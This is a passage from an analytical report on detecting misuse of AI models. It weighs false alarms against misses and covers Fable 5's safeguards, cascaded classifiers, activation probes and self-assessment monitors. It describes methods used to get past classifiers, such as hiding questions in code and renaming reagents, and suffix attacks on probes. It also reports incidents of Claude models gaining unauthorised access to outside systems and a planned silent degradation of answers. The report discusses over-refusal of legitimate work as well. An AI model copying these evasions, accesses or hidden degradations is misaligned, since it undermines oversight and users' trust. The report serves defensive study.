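| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 26% | 99%, 99% |

In these results, hard requests did not always cause more false alarms. HiddenDetect and SaP flagged OR-Bench prompts about as often as ordinary ones, while SelfDefend flagged more than half of the OR-Bench prompts. Retraining helped SelfDefend without reducing its detections, but it reduced SaP's detections by nearly half. All these rates exclude the OR-Bench prompts that the protected model refused.

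Both collections consist mostly of questions that a careful reader can recognize as harmless. Professional requests are often harder to label. MTK's developers give the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A shoplifter could send the same text, and a detector given only the prompt couldn't distinguish between them. A benchmark that labels the prompt "safe" therefore assumes that a shop owner sent it.

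BELLS makes part of this ambiguity explicit by dividing its 990 plainly worded prompts equally into benign, borderline and harmful. It also has more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of these prompts, so the results show whether a filter responds to harmfulness or to form. Some commercial filters flagged even a request for a hot chocolate recipe when it came in a jailbreak template. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the plainly worded requests in some dangerous categories, such as hacking. Mariaccia and colleagues ran these tests in early 2025, so newer versions may do better.

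If $A$ is the share of harmful jailbreaks caught and $D$ the share of plainly worded harmful requests caught, the overall score is

$$\mathrm{BELLS} = 0.25\,A + 0.25\,D + 0.5\,(1-\mathrm{FPR})$$

A filter that flags either nothing or everything scores 0.5. The false positive rate here covers only the plainly worded benign prompts. Mariaccia and colleagues leave out the borderline prompts because it is unclear whether they are harmful. A filter could therefore flag all 330 plainly worded borderline prompts without lowering its score, even though hard legitimate requests are most likely to fall in that group.

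### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Whether a given false-positive rate is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an input is manipulative, given its internal signals $x$. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Flagging the input has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

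$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

so the developer should flag an input when the odds of manipulation exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

Those odds equal the odds before anyone looks at the signals, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio compares how probable the signals are in an attack with how probable they are in a benign input. The rule then becomes

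$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{manipulative})}{P(x \mid \text{benign})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the first factor on the right is 9,999. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the right-hand side is 0.9999, so any evidence that favours manipulation justifies an alarm. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the evidence must favour manipulation by about 100 to 1. If a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, the developer should flag an input unless the evidence favours a benign explanation by more than 100 to 1.

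The table applies the rule to the service with 10 million requests and 1,000 attacks a day. Its figures are based on the assumption that benign and attack scores are normally distributed with equal variances and means three standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.983.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | FPR | TPR | False alarms a day | Attacks missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12% | 48.6% | 12,000 | 514 |
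| 10,000 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 668,000 | 67 |
| 1,000,000 | 51.4% | 99.9% | 5.1 million | 1 |

In the middle row, the detector raises about 716 false alarms for every attack it catches. Flagging still does less harm on these assumptions, because the false alarms and misses together are equivalent to the harm of 1.3 million false alarms a day, compared with 10 million if the detector flagged nothing. Low precision alone therefore does not show that a threshold is wrong, but the lower the precision, the more the case for that threshold depends on the assumed harm of a miss.

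Weighting error rates in a benchmark implies an assumption about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. BELLS gives one percentage point of false positive rate the same weight as one percentage point of detection rate, averaged over its two kinds of harmful prompt. If 1 in 10,000 prompts is harmful, that weighting is right only if a miss is as bad as 9,999 false alarms.

The likelihood ratio also shows a weakness in detectors built from normal behaviour alone. They estimate only the ratio's denominator, which is how likely the signals are among benign inputs. Suppose a virology question produces signals seen in 1 in 10,000 benign requests. If those signals are just as rare among attacks, the ratio is 1 and the signals are no evidence of manipulation, but the detector would still give the question a very high anomaly score.

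The harm counted against a missed attack should include only what an alarm would have prevented, which is little if the attacker can get the same help from another public model. The harm from a false alarm depends partly on the user. A refusal may only annoy someone with a passing question about a field, but it may make the system useless to someone who works in that field.

False alarms can also be uneven because misuse could do more harm in some fields than in others. A developer who thinks misuse of biology could be catastrophic should set a lower threshold for flagging biology requests than cooking requests. Biologists would then get more false alarms even if their scores were no higher than anyone else's.

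### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made this kind of choice openly in June 2026. Two months earlier, it had limited its first Mythos-class model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with enough safeguards for the general public. Anthropic gave a small group of partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

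#### What the safeguards detect

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the two models, lists new classifiers that trigger on topics related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy a model by training on its outputs. They detect content as well as manipulation, so a plainly worded question from an honest user can trigger them.

According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, which draws on the system card, the cybersecurity safeguards first screen the model's internal activations for signs of misuse, and a separate classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. Anthropic trained the new classifiers on examples of prohibited cyber exchanges and on attacks from automated testers, so they are closer to detectors that learn from known attacks than to pure anomaly detectors.

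Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology classifiers as smaller AI systems trained from a written set of rules and doesn't mention activations. Complaints about blocked biology questions are therefore evidence about the harm false alarms cause, but not about activation-based detection in particular.

Anthropic (2026) explains that a flagged request in its apps goes automatically to the latest Claude Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and that the user is notified. Developers who use the model through its main API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic acknowledges that it prioritized coverage and robustness so that it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision afterwards.

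#### Under 5% of sessions

Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a fallback, according to the Italian technology site ilSoftware.it. This figure counts sessions instead of requests and includes correct alarms, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users. If 3% of sessions involved biology or cybersecurity and every one of them fell back, the total could still be below 5%.

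Independent tests suggest a distribution roughly like that. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic may have meant to block some of those questions, so that figure isn't a false-positive rate either. Even so, the results clearly differed enormously between topics, which the average doesn't show.

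Tests of the model without its classifiers would have missed this difference. The system card reports very low rates of over-refusal for the model itself in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. An over-refusal benchmark needs to test the whole system that people use, including any separate detector in front of the model.

Individual users reported false alarms. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, describes being moved to the weaker model after asking "What is protein?", although the question worked normally soon afterwards. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology had triggered the safeguards. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post, and the security specialist Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write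 secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. These reports do not show how often such errors occurred.

#### A safeguard that users couldn't see

The strongest criticism concerned requests for help developing frontier AI models. Anthropic had planned to reduce the quality of the model's answers to these requests without telling the user. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods included changing the prompt and adding steering vectors to the model's activations to alter its behaviour. Critics argued that this would stop academics from testing the model properly or doing AI research in the public interest. The researcher Nathan Lambert objected that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is misaligned. Within two days, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

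False alarms became more common when Anthropic made its secret Claude safeguard visible. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company as saying that invisible safeguards can be narrower and produce very few false positives, but that they were "the wrong tradeoff". A visible safeguard has to block a wider range of requests because an attacker who sees each alarm can keep changing a request until it gets through. But users can't report false alarms they can't see, so it is hard for outsiders to check a claim that an invisible safeguard produces very few.

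#### The safety margin

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on the two models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

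The company had found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. So by its account, the original misses had given attackers almost nothing new, and the correction caused more false alarms for legitimate programmers. For a developer, the consequences of a miss evidently include how a government may react, as well as any direct harm.

The same post explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that it knows are probably benign, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass. This follows from weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms, when the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a miss does far more harm than 10,000 false alarms. The margin also protects against jailbreaks, because an attack that makes a request look slightly safer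 than it is may unlock only material in the margin and not the dangerous material beyond it.

In a later post, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes:

- **Prohibited:** requests such as writing ransomware, which Fable 5 should always block.
- **High-risk dual use:** work such as penetration testing, where a client pays someone to break into its systems. Fable 5 blocks this too, although it is part of many security professionals' daily work.
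- **Low-risk dual use:** work that helps defenders more than attackers, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Many of these requests should pass, but the safety margin blocks a large fraction.
- **Benign:** secure coding, debugging and analysing malware, among others. Anthropic doesn't intend to block these and regards any blocks as probable false positives.

Suiche's request for secure code belongs in the last class. Palmiotti's field, offensive security, falls largely in the second, where blocks are deliberate policy, so a more accurate detector wouldn't remove them.

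#### Later figures

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now pass much more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, so professional researchers gained much less than people with everyday questions, and the fallback rate for some specialists may hardly have changed.

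Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reports that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The 60% therefore overstates how much better the detector became at telling benign requests from harmful ones. The figure is also a relative reduction, so it doesn't give the share of legitimate specialist requests that the safeguards still flag.

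### The case for more false alarms and the case for fewer

Anthropic defends its launch policy mainly by pointing to the size of the possible harm. It judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and that such people know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also compares the policy with delaying the release, rather than with releasing the model without safeguards. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have kept the model from everyone for weeks or months. By that comparison, a biologist whose question goes to Opus has lost little, because they would have used Opus during a delay anyway.

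Some people outside the company agree. A practitioner quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* said it was better to catch too many people at launch and relax the safeguards over time. Similarly, Mariaccia and colleagues argue that vendors of commercial filters may avoid false alarms because these are expensive for business, and so miss too much.

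The case against refusal starts from the fact that the same fields produce both benefits and dangers. Anthropic notes that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. It also cites a long-standing view among cybersecurity specialists that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. Blocking such work can therefore leave systems open to the attacks the safeguard is supposed to prevent.

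The value of an alarm also depends on whether it stops the people who could do the most harm. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such safeguards slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop those with enough time, resources and motivation. If he is right, the alarm prevents less harm than a test on ordinary attacks suggests, while honest users still face all of its false alarms. The test results are mixed. A public bug bounty of about 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards for single questions about exploiting vulnerabilities in a few hours, but didn't manage to complete a long attack.

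Better benchmarks can't settle how bad a missed attack is on average, because that depends on probabilities too small to measure directly. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as a trillion false alarms. If one missed attack in 100 million leads to a catastrophe, the average miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. If one in a million does, it is as bad as a million. For the hypothetical detector above, the best false-positive rate is 6.7% in the first case and 51% in the second. Two reasonable people with the same test results could therefore choose very different thresholds. The argument for a very low threshold is much stronger for requests that could help make a biological weapon than for debugging, where the possible harm is smaller and other models offer similar help.

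Information about the user can reduce the conflict where the prompt alone can't. Anthropic now runs verification programmes for security and life-science professionals, who get models with looser safeguards. Vetting changes the base rate in the rule that weighs misses against false alarms. If attackers are a hundred times rarer among approved users, the evidence needed for an alarm rises a hundredfold. If a miss counts as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the hypothetical detector's best false-positive rate would then fall from 6.7% to 0.12%. But attackers would have a reason to steal or borrow approved accounts, and each one who succeeded would raise the base rate again.

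## Staged screening and responses short of refusal

Vetting changes the base rate by sorting users. A developer can also change it by sorting requests with a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens every request and a slower, more accurate one examines only those the first flags. The second detector receives far fewer requests, and a much larger share of them are attacks, so more of its alarms are true.

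### How a second stage raises precision

Suppose the service with 10 million requests and 1,000 attacks a day uses a first stage with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 950 attacks and 499,950 benign requests. These go to a second stage before anyone refuses or reviews them. The second stage flags 95% of the attacks and 0.2% of the benign requests it receives.

| | Attacks | Benign requests | Share that are attacks |
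|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the first stage | 950 | 499,950 | 0.19% |
| After the second stage | about 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The first stage multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 (95% divided by 5%), and the second multiplies them by 475. The odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:526 after the first stage and 0.9:1 after the second. A single detector would need an FPR of 0.01% to do as well. At one minute per alarm, four people could review the remaining alarms, compared with about 210 for the single detector with an FPR of 1%.

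The 0.2% applies only to benign requests that the first stage has already flagged, so testing the second stage on ordinary traffic doesn't measure that rate. Suppose the second stage alone would flag 0.2% of all benign requests, or about 20,000 a day. If the two stages make independent errors, adding the first stage removes 95% of those false alarms and only 5% of the detections.

But both stages may flag the same virology question. If the second stage flags 2% of the benign requests it receives, half of its false alarms remain, about 10,000 a day, and precision falls to 8.3%. In the worst case, the first stage flags all 20,000 benign requests that the second would flag, so it saves computing time but doesn't improve precision.

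The two stages should therefore have different weaknesses. EleutherAI found that different distance scores on the same activations gave almost the same results, so using two such scores in sequence would add little. A text classifier is a more promising second stage for an activation-based detector.

A cascade also can't catch an attack that the first stage misses, so developers give the first stage a low threshold. If attackers learn to evade it 80% of the time, the cascade catches at most 20% of their attacks, however good the second stage is. The developer would struggle to notice this evasion from ordinary traffic. In the example, the first stage leaves 50 attacks a day among 9.5 million unflagged requests. A random sample of 1% of those requests would contain one attack every two days on average.

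### Monitors that reuse the model's activations

The first stage runs on every request, so it has to use little computation. In the 2025 Anthropic paper *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether detectors that reuse what the protected model has already computed could identify prompts asking for help with biological weapons. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, many in jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages.

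One detector was a linear probe that scores every token and keeps a running average:

$$\mathrm{EMA}_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,\mathrm{EMA}_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, between 0 and 1, and the prompt's score is the highest value the average reaches. If all other tokens score 0, a single token with a score of 1 raises the average only to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875. Kramár and colleagues used a rolling average on long prompts for the same purpose.

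Another detector was a copy of the model's last layer that the researchers retrained to classify prompts. It reuses the output of the model's earlier layers, so it adds only about one layer's worth of computation.

To compare detectors, the researchers averaged the true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. This measure reflects performance at strict thresholds much better than ordinary AUROC. The probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model. The retrained layer did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the protected model.

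They then used each detector as the first stage in front of a full-sized classifier. If $f$ is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, the cost per harmless prompt is

$$\text{cost} = \text{cost of stage 1} + f \times \text{cost of stage 2}$$

Cunningham and colleagues use an illustrative figure of about 0.1% for the probe's compute relative to the full-sized classifier's, because Anthropic keeps the real figures confidential. If the probe sends 5% of prompts to the classifier, the total is 5.1% of the compute needed to run the classifier on every prompt, a reduction of almost 20 times. In the tests, the best first stages reduced compute by more than 10 times without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the full-sized classifier alone, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to uncorrelated errors.

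However, nobody had attacked these detectors directly. The human-written attacks in the test came from people trying to get past other classifiers on other models. The researchers warn that a first stage that does well on a fixed test may still be the easiest part of the system to fool.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic designed to screen Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system checked prompts and answers with separate classifiers. Attackers got past it by scattering a question through a file of computer code, or by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answer. The researchers switched to an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This roughly halved the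 number of serious vulnerabilities per attempt but required 50% more computation.

In the final system, a linear probe reads Sonnet 4.5's activations for every exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that the researchers made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score combines the two:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

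Each $z$ is a score before conversion to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, or a probability of 77%. In a simple cascade, the classifier's low score would have cleared the exchange.

Combining the scores helps because the detectors make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the rankings from the probe and a text classifier were less correlated than those from two text classifiers. The combination also let fewer attacks through than either detector alone. The researchers chose the weights for that comparison on the test data itself, which somewhat inflates the result, although nearly equal weights also worked well.

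The probe has to judge each token before the rest of the answer exists, but the training labels cover whole exchanges. An answer that turns harmful in its last paragraph may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of such openings. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and then weight the training error at each position by

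$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, as in their experiments, two positions with averages of −2 and 2 get weights of 0.02 and 0.98, so the harmless opening hardly counts. A confident alarm on a harmless exchange incurs a heavy penalty. Without these two changes, the probe missed more attacks.

The probe also takes very little compute. By the paper's estimate, a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

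The table compares the final system with earlier versions. Attackers had eight target questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
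| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that screening uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of what it takes to run the model, if the protected model is Claude Opus 4.

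The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. But the vulnerability counts being compared, one and five, are small. At the rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, the chance of finding one or no vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would have been about 48%. At the rate for the oldest system, it would still have been about 12%. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

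Anthropic also argues that attackers have a much harder time manipulating a model's internal representations than its output. MTK's developers got suffix attacks past two activation-based detectors nearly every time, but they could compute gradients through the model. People attacking Claude see only its answers, so Anthropic's claim may well hold for Claude even if it doesn't hold for detectors on open models.

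### Why a refusal rate is not a false-positive rate

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, a trial in which the system scores real traffic without affecting the answers. It ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The paper defines the figure as the share of all queries refused, but Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". These measures differ because the share of all queries refused includes attacks that the system was right to refuse. Calculating a false-positive rate would require someone to establish which queries were harmless.

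The refusal rate does put a ceiling on the false-positive rate. If $q$ is the share of all queries that the system refuses, then even if every refusal were a mistake,

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{q}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. When attacks are rare, $1-\pi$ is almost 1, so the FPR is at most about 0.05%. It could be far lower. If 1 in 2,000 queries were an attack and the system caught them all without error, it would also refuse 0.05%.

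Precision is much harder to infer than the FPR because it depends heavily on the number of attacks. On 10 million queries a day, the system would refuse 5,000. With 1,000 attacks and a TPR of 90%, 900 of those refusals would be correct, which gives a precision of 18% and an FPR of 0.041%. With 100 attacks and the same TPR, precision would fall to 1.8%, while the FPR would rise only to 0.049%.

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the system refused about 0.9% of the exchanges it escalated. Nearly all of those exchanges are probably benign, so the second stage wrongly flagged at most roughly 0.9% of the benign ones. This upper limit is between the 0.2% and the 2% in the worked example.

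Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its first system. But in the researchers' comparison, their version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop was about a third. The cascade without a probe refused fewer queries than the final system. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, and its score still carries slightly more than half the weight after escalation. Scientists may therefore see more refusals than the average suggests.

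### What to do with a flagged request

A false alarm does as much harm as the response to it. The table compares six responses.

| Response | Effect of a false alarm on an honest user | What a correct alarm prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | All help with this request |
| Weaker model | A worse answer | Help that only the stronger model could give |
| Warning | A short interruption | Injections that the user didn't know about, but few jailbreaks |
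| Verified access | One application, or exclusion for those who don't qualify | Help to attackers who can't pass the vetting |
| Human review | A stranger reads the conversation, and the answer may have to wait | The harm, if the answer waits; otherwise only later misuse |
| Passive logging | Nothing visible, though the provider may keep the conversation | Nothing immediately |

Refusal can make a capable model much less useful in some fields. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted its refusals as failures. The loss from switching to a weaker model looks smaller. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may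 have been easier or harder than the rest, so the gap only roughly measures what users lose.

A model can also answer part of a request. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic says the right response to sensitive questions in biology or cybersecurity is "rarely a flat refusal". The company recommends helping with legitimate requests while leaving out operational details that could enable harm.

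Worse answers do more harm if users don't know about them. Before Anthropic withdrew its hidden safeguard against AI development after protests, it had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests would have got worse answers, without the users being told which. The software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's estimate and objected to a model silently corrupting its replies.

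Warnings work best against prompt injection, because the user is usually the victim. An assistant booking a trip can tell the user that a hotel's page contains instructions addressed to AI systems and ask whether to continue. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and a warning mainly reveals that the detector flagged the attempt.

Verified access replaces repeated refusals with a single application, but an exemption is valuable to an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic admitted someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every human message from the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack tests.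 Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They could do this by hand only because the earlier steps had left so few transcripts to read. The result doesn't show how many harmful chats Sonnet 5 missed.

A milder response can justify a lower threshold, provided that it still prevents enough harm. Suppose a missed attack does as much harm as 1,000 wrongful refusals. Switching to a weaker model does a fifth as much harm to an honest user as refusing, but prevents only 60% of the harm of an attack. If $p$ is the probability that a request is an attack, the expected net benefits are

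$$B_{\text{refuse}} = 1000\,p - (1-p), \qquad B_{\text{switch}} = 600\,p - 0.2\,(1-p)$$

Switching models is better than doing nothing when the odds of an attack exceed 1 to 3,000, and refusing is better than switching when they exceed 1 to 500. In the cascade above, a request that the first stage flags has odds of about 1 to 526, so a developer with only that detector should switch models. If the developer adds the second stage, requests that both stages flag have odds of 0.9 to 1, and the developer should refuse them. Requests that the second stage clears have odds of about 1 to 10,500 and should go through normally.

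### Self-assessment

In October 2026, Anthropic described a monitor that leads only to logging and review (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). After each of Claude's responses, the monitor adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether a request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation. The user sees neither the instruction nor the assessment.

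The signal is a written judgement instead of a score computed from activations. It also needs little extra computation, for a similar reason: the model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results. A Bengali newspaper report, Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, puts the extra computation at under 2%.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That classifier is a model with a written prompt, so these figures measure agreement between two AI systems. If there were 1,000 harmful conversations and the classifier flagged 800 of them and nothing else, self-assessment would flag 624 of those 800. It could also flag anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its true-positive rate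 could be between 62% and 82%. Any of the 200 it flagged would be counted as false positives. This is a real possibility, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

A 1% error rate is far too high for blocking, because nearly all the alarms would be false if harmful conversations are rare. Self-assessment also runs after the response, too late to stop it. Business Today describes self-assessment as passive monitoring for offline review, with separate real-time safeguards still responsible for blocking.

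The same error rate is more tolerable when a flag leads only to review. Reviewers can start with the conversations marked most urgent and look for accounts with many flags. If an honest user has 100 conversations, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of ten or more flags is below one in 10 million. Prothom Alo reports that in August the system found more than 100,000 cases of child sexual abuse material or related requests linked to a single customer. But false alarms on one account are seldom independent. A toxicologist's legitimate work may also produce ten flags in 100 conversations, so a person still has to read some of them.

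Self-assessment may detect new kinds of misuse better than a detector trained on known kinds. When the researchers left fraud and cyberattacks out of the training examples, self-assessment still found 90% of these cases, according to Prothom Alo.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak able to gain the model's cooperation may also distort its self-assessment. A small separate classifier understands less, but the jailbreak hasn't already influenced it. Zhao and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that a model may still register harm after a jailbreak has weakened its refusal. But an attacker who knows about the check could add text telling the model how to answer it. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model can't bypass by argument.

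Review also reduces honest users' privacy, because Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a service for businesses, opened in November 2026, that looks for patterns across several requests and sends flagged transcripts to the customer's own security team. Anthropic receives information about the alarms but not the prompts or responses. However, when the service wrongly flags an employee's conversation, the transcript goes to their employer.

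### Checking only consequential actions

An AI agent reads a lot of text and takes many small steps, but only a few steps, such as making a payment, sending an e-mail or deleting a file, can do serious harm. Most injections have to change one of these actions to achieve anything. A developer can therefore check only these actions, which leaves many more benign steps than attacks unchecked.

Suppose a service's agents take 10 million steps a day, including 1,000 that an attacker has manipulated. Of the 10 million, 200,000 are consequential, including 900 of the manipulated ones. The detector flags 90% of manipulated steps and 0.1% of the others.

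| | All steps | Consequential actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Steps checked | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Base rate | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Attacks caught | 900 | 810 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 199 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 80% |

Both columns use the same detector, but checking only consequential actions loses 90 detections and avoids 9,800 false alarms. In practice, the FPR might rise, because a legitimate payment resembles a fraudulent one more than a weather query does. Even at an FPR of 1%, precision would be 29%. With so few alarms, the agent can ask the user to confirm the action instead of refusing.

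The method fails if the developer's list leaves out an action that matters. An injection that makes an assistant praise a hotel's breakfast changes only the text of an answer, so a check on payments and e-mails would miss it.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same kind of selection, used to search about 481 million transcripts of tests, training runs and other internal work for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which any such incident would have required, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed, compared with one for every 120 million in the full collection.

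An earlier search had covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed the models could have had internet access. It left out some transcripts in which the models also had access, and one of the four incidents occurred in those.
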